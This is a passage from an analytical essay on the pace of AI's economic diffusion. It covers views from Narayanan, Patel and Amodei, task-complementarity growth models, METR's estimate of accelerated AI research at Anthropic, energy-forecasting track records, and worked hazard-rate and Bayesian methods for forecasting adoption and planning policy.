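Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it hard to pool what they learn. Firms also have to reorganise, a point Narayanan and Kapoor support with the forty-year delay in factory electrification. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because productivity gains were already visible by 1900 in places with cheap hydroelectric power.

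Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepted that the framework might stop working after a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Even then, he does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

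Narayanan also predicts that when AI can do any task people can specify, people will still have to handle the loosely defined work between tasks, which will limit the pace of change. Programming is a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. It is unclear how much users have gained.

Others who expect slow change disagree about how slow it will be. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, though he also stresses how steady economic growth has been. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, suggests the change could take a century, because AI has given most people few tangible new goods and society resists change more than it used to. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but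 argues that a slow start does not make AI like earlier technologies.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap mostly shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but the questionnaire told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap is not a forecast of how long adoption will take.

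### The case for fast diffusion

People already own the phones and computers they need to use AI, which removes one long delay in adoption. Firms might also find AI easier to adopt than a machine if it could take over a job the way a new employee does.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, expected early models to need a lot of tedious integration work and later ones to act as "drop-in remote workers" that need little. If the later models arrive before firms have finished integrating the early ones, AI's economic value could jump.

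Firms that expect AI models to become easier to use have a reason to wait, as do buyers of a machine whose price is falling. If many of these firms wait, their use of AI will stay low until the easier models arrive and then rise at all of them at the same time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for models that are not yet good enough. He points out that skilled immigrants fit into the economy almost immediately. A humanlike AI should fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. A firm could also avoid the risk of hiring someone new by copying an AI worker that had already proved itself.

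Patel thought the models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do this, but they would need to train it again for the next laboratory's slides, and again for the next small task. Patel thought it might be another 5 to 10 years before AI could learn on the job as well as people do, and that it would then spread extremely fast.

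The argument that a firm can take on AI as it would a new employee is convincing for vacant jobs but less so for reorganisation. A new employee joins a firm already set up for human workers, where managers know how to supervise people and the law is fairly clear about who is responsible for employees' mistakes. AT&T took decades to install dial telephones everywhere, even though they could match operators in large cities by about 1917.

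Patel measures AI's usefulness by revenue. He put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that he covers. Even a ten-thousandfold gap would close in about eight years at the 2024 rate and in about four and a half at the 2026 rate, although growth would almost certainly slow before then. Revenue also understates AI's usefulness, because competition from free models pushes prices below what AI is worth to its users.

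Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would hold AI back at first, but that AI would increasingly find ways around them. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he described two exponential curves, one for capability and a later one for diffusion. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He said large companies take months longer than individual programmers to adopt the same coding tool because they have to complete legal and security checks. This example directly answers Patel, since the tool is equally capable in both cases. But Amodei has a commercial interest in rapid adoption.

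### How the last tasks limit output

Economists have a model that can produce both a long delay and a sudden change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated output as the product of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In a simple version, AI does a share s of the tasks with productivity A, and people do the rest with productivity H:

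Y = [s·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the weakest ones limit output. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/H)

Suppose A and H both start at 1, and AI then becomes 100 times as productive at the tasks it does.

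| Share of tasks that AI does | Output | Output if AI were infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles output, and making AI better at those tasks adds almost nothing. Automating the final 1% also doubles output, but from 50 to 100 times its starting level. If AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, growth will therefore stay modest for many years, despite impressive AI, before output soars. People could easily mistake the slow early growth for proof that human bottlenecks are permanent.

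These results depend heavily on σ. If it is 0.8 instead of 0.5, automating half the tasks raises output 5.3-fold rather than twofold. They also depend on whether people move to the remaining tasks. If everyone whose work AI took over did so and was equally good at the new work, H would double and output would rise 3.9-fold, even with σ = 0.5.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulated the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that automation would speed up growth, but so gradually that output would be only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than without the acceleration. The simulation shows how strongly weak links can hold back growth, but because it is based on past automation, it can't show whether AI will take over the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did.

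### Which complements can AI help to build?

The answer depends on whether better AI can also supply the complements firms are missing. It can help with all of the following, but much more with some than with others.

| Complement | What better AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing, testing and connecting programs | Security checks and decisions about what to build |
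| Data access | Searching, cleaning and interpreting records | Getting permission, and finding out what nobody has written down |
| Trust and liability | Reducing errors and documenting each step | Observing enough real cases, and settling who pays for mistakes |
| Regulation | Preparing applications and analysing evidence | Trials on people, public consultation and votes |
| Physical equipment | Designing machines and controlling existing ones | Manufacturing, delivery and installation |
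| Chips and power | Designing chips and writing programs that need fewer of them | Building factories, power stations and grid connections |

AI helps most with software. A firm that once needed a year of programming to connect its old systems may now need weeks. AI can also train staff and draft a plan for reorganising the work. But managers still have to agree on the plan, and employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to share what they know.

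Trust is harder to speed up. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that an AI system makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Even if the hospital finds no serious errors, it has to check about 30,000 cases, which takes 300 days at 100 a day. Ten hospitals that shared their results could finish in a month. But if the developer releases a new model every three months, a hospital working alone would never finish testing one before the next arrived. Rapid progress could then delay adoption, unless the hospital assumed that each new model was at least as safe as the last.

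Better AI could shorten some regulatory delays indirectly, by helping to find more effective drugs. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs have small or uncertain effects, and he points out how quickly regulators authorised the Covid vaccines. Statistical theory supports his argument, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a trial that measures survival after five years still takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

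How much AI shortens the lag for physical equipment depends largely on how many existing machines it could put to better use. Patel regards robotics mainly as a software problem, because people can already do useful work by controlling today's robots remotely. If he is right, better AI could make those robots useful without new hardware. But AI's own growth makes chips and power scarcer, as it has already done with memory chips. More efficient models partly offset this, but a new chip factory still takes several years to build.

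### Faster research at Anthropic

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than almost any other employer. Anthropic, for example, owns the models, the code and most of the data its researchers need. Its staff understand AI unusually well, and its failed experiments rarely harm customers.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not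 cause it.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

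Even at Anthropic, computing power seems to have limited the gain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's model, progress comes from training compute and from research that makes better use of it. If each normally contributes one unit a year, research must contribute three for the total to double from two to four while compute still contributes one.

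Research in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, researchers must do nine times as much work to triple the speed of research (√9 = 3). Cotra puts the figure at about ten, because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but METR's early-2025 trial showed developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

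With σ = 0.5, the same ninefold gain would make research only 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast. That happens to match METR's estimate for models from all companies, so it isn't possible to tell from the published figures how strongly weak links hold back AI research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

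METR's finding is still evidence against part of Narayanan's position. In his note on Anthropic's automation figures, he stressed that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. At Anthropic, automation and faster progress now seem to go together, at least on tasks with clear answers. But Bot Mutiny also reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, which fits Narayanan's expectation that people would still be part of the process.

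Other firms may not see a similar acceleration. Much of their work has no clear right answer, so neither the AI nor its users can quickly tell whether it has succeeded. Anthropic's researchers can also use models the company has not released. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include those models, and that data on public models alone could reflect a single jump. Finally, METR measured capability, which other firms still have to turn into something their customers want.

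But they will get better models sooner. If developers sustain the faster pace, a hospital will receive two years' worth of improvements in one. That could save it a lot of programming, but it would still have to check 30,000 cases.

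## How can one forecast when the change will come and how steep it will be?

Energy forecasters have underestimated some new technologies and overestimated others. They assumed that solar power would stop growing when it was about to multiply, and they expected continued growth from nuclear power when it was about to stall.

### Solar panels and reactors

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the first mistake repeatedly. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes researcher Auke Hoekstra's chart of the agency's projections. Each projection started from the latest figure for yearly solar installations and held it constant, although installations had been growing fast. Suppose installations are 100 this year and grow 30% a year. A flat projection gives a total of 500 for the next five years, but the actual total is about 1,176. Updating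 the starting point every year doesn't fix this, because the assumed growth rate is still wrong.

A review of the agency's yearly outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of overall energy demand were largely accurate, pv magazine reports. That accuracy hid errors in the projections for individual energy sources. Since the solar projections were far too low, the projections for some other sources must have been too high. According to Energy Bulletin, the agency greatly overstated demand for coal and oil.

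Some of these projections were scenarios, which show what would happen if governments kept to certain policies. Such scenarios can be sound and still be poor forecasts if policy keeps changing. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that in December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewable energy than it had two years earlier. But pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports a 5% cut to the renewables forecast, mainly because of solar. A forecaster who routinely adjusted the agency's numbers sharply upward would have had no warning of a slowdown.

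Nuclear power shows the other error. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104. Utilities had been ordering reactors quickly, and the orders looked like strong evidence because they were commitments. Then growth in electricity demand slowed, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of the orders. The technology worked, but the commission had assumed that reactors would have the financing and customers they needed.

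### Experts against trend lines

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested experts against simple formulas. They took past forecasts for six energy technologies and compared them with actual costs in 2019. The formulas were versions of two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

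cost = initial cost × (total production / initial total production)^(−b)

If each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20% and total production grows 40% a year, Wright's law and Moore's law both give a fall in cost of about 10% a year. If growth in total production slows to 10% a year, Wright's law gives a fall of only 3% a year, while Moore's law still gives 10%. Forecasting cost with Wright's law therefore requires a forecast of production first.

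The formulas did better than the experts. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The experts were also more confident, generally giving narrower ranges than the formulas in forecasts for 2030. One of the researchers cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covered one period and technologies whose costs are correlated. Because of that correlation, six successes provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one or two independent tests than from six.

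The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has achieved it. According to the same article, adoption of renewable energy lagged even where costs were lower than forecast, because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. An adoption forecast therefore has to account for such obstacles as well as costs.

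AI forecasters have a similar record. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021, correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the essay's technical predictions held up but that most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Extrapolation works best for capability because there is a trend to work from.

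### Building a forecast in steps

A forecaster first has to name an outcome and say how to measure it, because a claim like "AI transforms radiology" is too vague to be right or wrong. A forecaster could instead predict that AI will issue the final report on half of routine chest X-rays in American hospitals, with no doctor checking it, and test that prediction against hospital records of who signed each report.

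The next step is to estimate separate dates for capability, complements and adoption. In radiology, capability means that AI matches radiologists in trials on ordinary patients. The complements include permission from regulators for AI to work unsupervised, insurance against errors, and a way for hospitals to get paid. Adoption begins when the first hospital uses the system routinely. A forecaster may know a lot about when the capability will arrive and almost nothing about when the complements will.

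Past cases then provide a starting estimate. They should have been delayed by the same kind of obstacle as the new case, so other medical tools that needed a regulator's permission are better guides here than other uses of AI. Using several cases is safer than using one, since Goodwin and colleagues found that averaging older products forecast more accurately than choosing the most similar. The cases have to include technologies that failed, which long-run averages of adoption lags leave out.

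Suppose a forecaster finds 14 comparable technologies that had all their complements in place. Their developers abandoned four, which suggests starting with a chance of about 30% that the change never comes. Of the other ten, six took off after waits that add up to 28 years. The remaining four have waited a total of 12 years so far. The hazard rate is the number of takeoffs divided by all the years of waiting:

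hazard = 6 / (28 + 12) = 15% a year

Leaving out the four that have not yet taken off would raise it to 21%. Some of those four may never take off, so both numbers are rough.

If a trigger event can come at any moment, the chance that it comes within t years of readiness is:

1 − e^(−hazard × t)

With a hazard of 15% a year, the chance that the change arrives is 26% within two years and 53% within five, assuming it will come eventually. Allowing for the 30% chance that it never comes reduces these to 18% and 37%. If the complements will not be ready for another three years, the five-year chance falls to 18%. Finding out whether they are ready can therefore change the five-year forecast by a factor of two.

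### What five quiet years show

Suppose the complements are ready and five years pass without a takeoff. That would be certain if the change were never coming, and has a 47% chance if it is. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of "never":

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.47) = 48%

The lack of a takeoff so far is only weak evidence that one will never come. It has raised the probability of "never" from 30% to 48%, but there is still a 28% chance of a takeoff in the next five years. Dismissing the technology at this point would be an overreaction. It would also be wrong to call a takeoff overdue, because with a constant hazard, a long wait doesn't make one any more likely next year.

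These results depend heavily on the hazard, which is hard to estimate from a few cases. Six takeoffs in 40 years of waiting are statistically compatible with a hazard from about 5.5% to 33% a year.

| Hazard a year | Trigger within 2 years, if it ever comes | Within 5 years, if it ever comes | Median wait | Chance of "never" after 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 22% | 13.9 years | 35% |
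| 15% | 26% | 53% | 4.6 years | 48% |
| 30% | 45% | 78% | 2.3 years | 66% |

A forecaster who started with a high hazard should learn more from quiet years than one who started with a low one. Quiet years are also evidence about the hazard itself. If all three values in the table seemed equally likely at first, the average hazard was about 17%. After five quiet years, the average falls to 12%, assuming the change is still coming, because a high hazard would probably have produced a takeoff by then.

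The forecaster should revise the hazard and redo the forecast when conditions change. A new law, a labour shortage or a large insurer's decision, for example, could suddenly raise the hazard.

### How steep the climb will be

Majority use may come much later than the trigger that starts the rise in adoption. Suppose AI already issues 10% of the X-ray reports when the trigger comes, and its share then follows a logistic curve. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, AI takes 4.4 years to reach half of the reports. Majority use within five years of readiness would then require the trigger to come in about the first seven months, and the chance of that is only 6%. At a growth rate of 2 a year, AI reaches half in 1.1 years, and the chance of majority use within five years is 31%. The chance of a trigger within five years is 37% in both cases.

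Forecasters can't reliably estimate this growth rate from early sales, as attempts to fit the Bass model showed. It is more useful to ask how many adopters the trigger would affect at once, and how alike they are. A change in national payment rules would affect every hospital on the same day, while a shortage of radiologists would reach hospitals at different times.

Suppliers also limit how fast adoption can rise. If they can install the system in only 8% of hospitals a year, going from 10% to 50% takes five years, even if every hospital orders it immediately. Software that hospitals already have could spread much faster, so software and equipment need different forecast curves.

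### Signs to watch

Average adoption is often a late signal because change can be nearly complete in one industry before it has started in others. If one of ten equal-sized industries goes from 10% to 90% adoption, the national average rises by only eight points. GDP reflects the change even later. An industry that produces 1% of national output could double its output per hour in two years and add only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Early GDP figures are also subject to revision. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) notes that statisticians raised American GDP for the third quarter of 2026 after the initial release.

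The following signs should usually move earlier, though each has a less exciting explanation too.

| Sign | What it would suggest | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users rely on the technology for more of their work | They have moved from trying it to depending on it | A low price encourages use that has little value |
| New firms organise themselves around it and win customers | The whole system works when nobody has to convert an old one | Investors are subsidising low prices |
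| Adopters remove the old process | They don't expect to go back | A firm in trouble is cutting costs |
| Employers change whom they plan to hire | Managers expect the work to change | The economy is weak |
| Suppliers accept liability, or insurers cover errors at a falling premium | Someone has enough data to price the risk | Competition among insurers is driving premiums down |
| Prices of complements change | A fall shows a bottleneck easing, while a rise shows demand outrunning supply | Speculative orders, or a shortage with another cause |

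The most informative sign is probably the removal of the old process. Among the cotton mills Damron studied, only those that had completely replaced steam and water with electricity were clearly more productive. The equivalent for X-rays would be hospitals that no longer schedule radiologists to check AI reports. Contract terms are also useful because someone loses money if the terms turn out to be wrong.

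For AI in general, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests watching whether adoption accelerates in heavily regulated industries such as health care. It also recommends tracking patents per dollar of research spending and the success rate of clinical trials to see whether AI is speeding up discovery. These last two measures are slow to show a change, since a trial that starts today may take years to produce results.

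Share prices react immediately, but each price combines several expectations, including how likely disruption is and when it will come. For example, if investors value a company using a required return of 9% and profit growth of 4%, about 63% of its value comes from profits more than ten years away. If they became certain that AI would destroy the business in exactly ten years, the shares should fall 63% today, even though profits would keep growing as expected for a decade. The shares would also fall 63% if investors saw a 63% chance of immediate ruin.

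A share price also reflects only what a company's owners expect to receive. If competition passes AI's benefits to customers, the economy can gain while shares in AI companies fall. A fall across the whole industry may be due to higher interest rates or trouble with financing. Share prices are therefore most useful for comparing similar companies that differ in their exposure to the technology.

### What forecasters expect from AI

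*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents were given three scenarios for AI capability in 2030 and told that actual use might lag behind capability. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

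On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Yet their median forecast for American GDP growth was only 2.5% a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 4.0% |
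| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The economists' most common reason for expecting so little from such capable AI was that it would spread slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. That history is a reasonable starting point, but it is a weak argument about 2045–49, when the rapid AI of 2030 would have had at least 15 years to spread. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, gives other reasons that apply better to the later period, including an ageing population, trade wars and limits on energy and chips.

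The medians also leave out much of the uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges for growth under rapid AI progress, the top tenth of the distribution for 2045–49 lay above 8.4% a year. They found that economists disagreed about the long run mostly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, rather than because they expected it at different times. They contrast this with the view in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) that the main dispute is about capability. If Karger and colleagues are right, economists would still disagree widely even if they knew exactly what future models could do. The sample is a weakness, since fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The answers also date from before March 2026.

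Two well-known forecasts show how much the result can depend on assumptions about adoption. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with different inputs. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving in that share. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect about 5% of output and forecast a total productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, which implies a saving of about 14%. If AI affected 25% of output at the same saving, the gain would be about 3.5%. Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points each year.

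*GATE* (2025), which describes a model built by the research organisation Epoch AI, makes almost the opposite assumption about diffusion, that firms put AI to work as soon as it is capable and there are enough chips to run it. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. With default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call extremely unlikely even though they work on the model. The model also implies that the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but the gap between model and reality could equally mean that the model leaves out important obstacles.

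Potlogea and Ho added several obstacles to their model, including workers who cannot change tasks and investors who doubt that full automation is possible. Simulated growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They acknowledge that the model has no explicit diffusion lag, and Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

The model is more useful for showing what could make automation abrupt. One setting determines how much of the remaining growth in training compute must happen before automation takes off. By default, automation rises from 20% of tasks to all of them over the last 55% of that growth, measured in factors of ten. If compute grew steadily by five factors of ten per decade, this rise would begin after about 10 years and take about 12. If the rise were confined to the last 20% of the growth, it would begin after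 17 years and take only 4. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for this setting.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives GDP in each scenario, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. Growth rates can be calculated from those figures.

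| Scenario | GDP in January 2030 ($ trillion) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 33.6 | 2.0% |
| Modest change | 34.1 | 2.4% |
| Substantial change | 36.3 | 4.1% |
| Extreme change | 44.4 | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In an accompanying survey, the median American adult's answers were closest to the substantial scenario. The public therefore expects faster growth than Karger's economists do, though neither group's view is evidence about which scenario will happen.

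Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already growing explosively. They still think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because AI will affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which is well above the economists' median and would be remarkable for a rich country.

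EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person will rise within one year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The odds of about four to one against imply a 20% chance, or a hazard of roughly 3% a year. One bet is weak evidence, but this one has a defined outcome, measure and deadline, which many published forecasts lack.

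Macroeconomists in a survey reported by Econbrowser thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next American recession, though their most common guess for its start was 2029 or later. Such a recession could reduce investment in AI but still prompt other firms to replace workers with it, so adoption would not necessarily slow.

### Preparing without a date

People who need a long time to prepare can't wait until the forecast is clear. Suppose a government could spend 10 on a retraining system that takes two years to set up and would prevent losses of 60 if it were ready when the change came. Starting a year later would leave the country without the system in the third year. With a hazard of 15% a year and a 30% chance that the change never comes, the chance of it arriving in that year is 7%, so the expected loss from waiting is 4.3. Waiting would save the government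 its money if the change came before work started and made the system pointless, but this is worth only about 1. Starting now is better, even though the change will probably not come in the third year and may never come.

The answer could reverse if the system cost much more or became obsolete quickly. According to AI Frontiers, governments that borrow against an AI boom could face a debt crisis if it never arrives, while those that expect little change could be left with unemployment systems too small for mass job losses. It therefore makes sense to start early on cheap steps that would help in most futures, and to wait on expensive ones until a sign agreed in advance appears.

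*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners revise long timelines if they see signs such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. It also warns that yearly reviews would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. But a sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a government needs two years to set up retraining and layoffs follow the sign within six months, it has to choose an earlier sign or begin without one.

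Even popular preparations may not happen in time. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining workers whose jobs AI threatens, and they expected it to bring more than two million people back into the labour force if AI progressed rapidly. But they gave retraining only a 10% chance of becoming policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.
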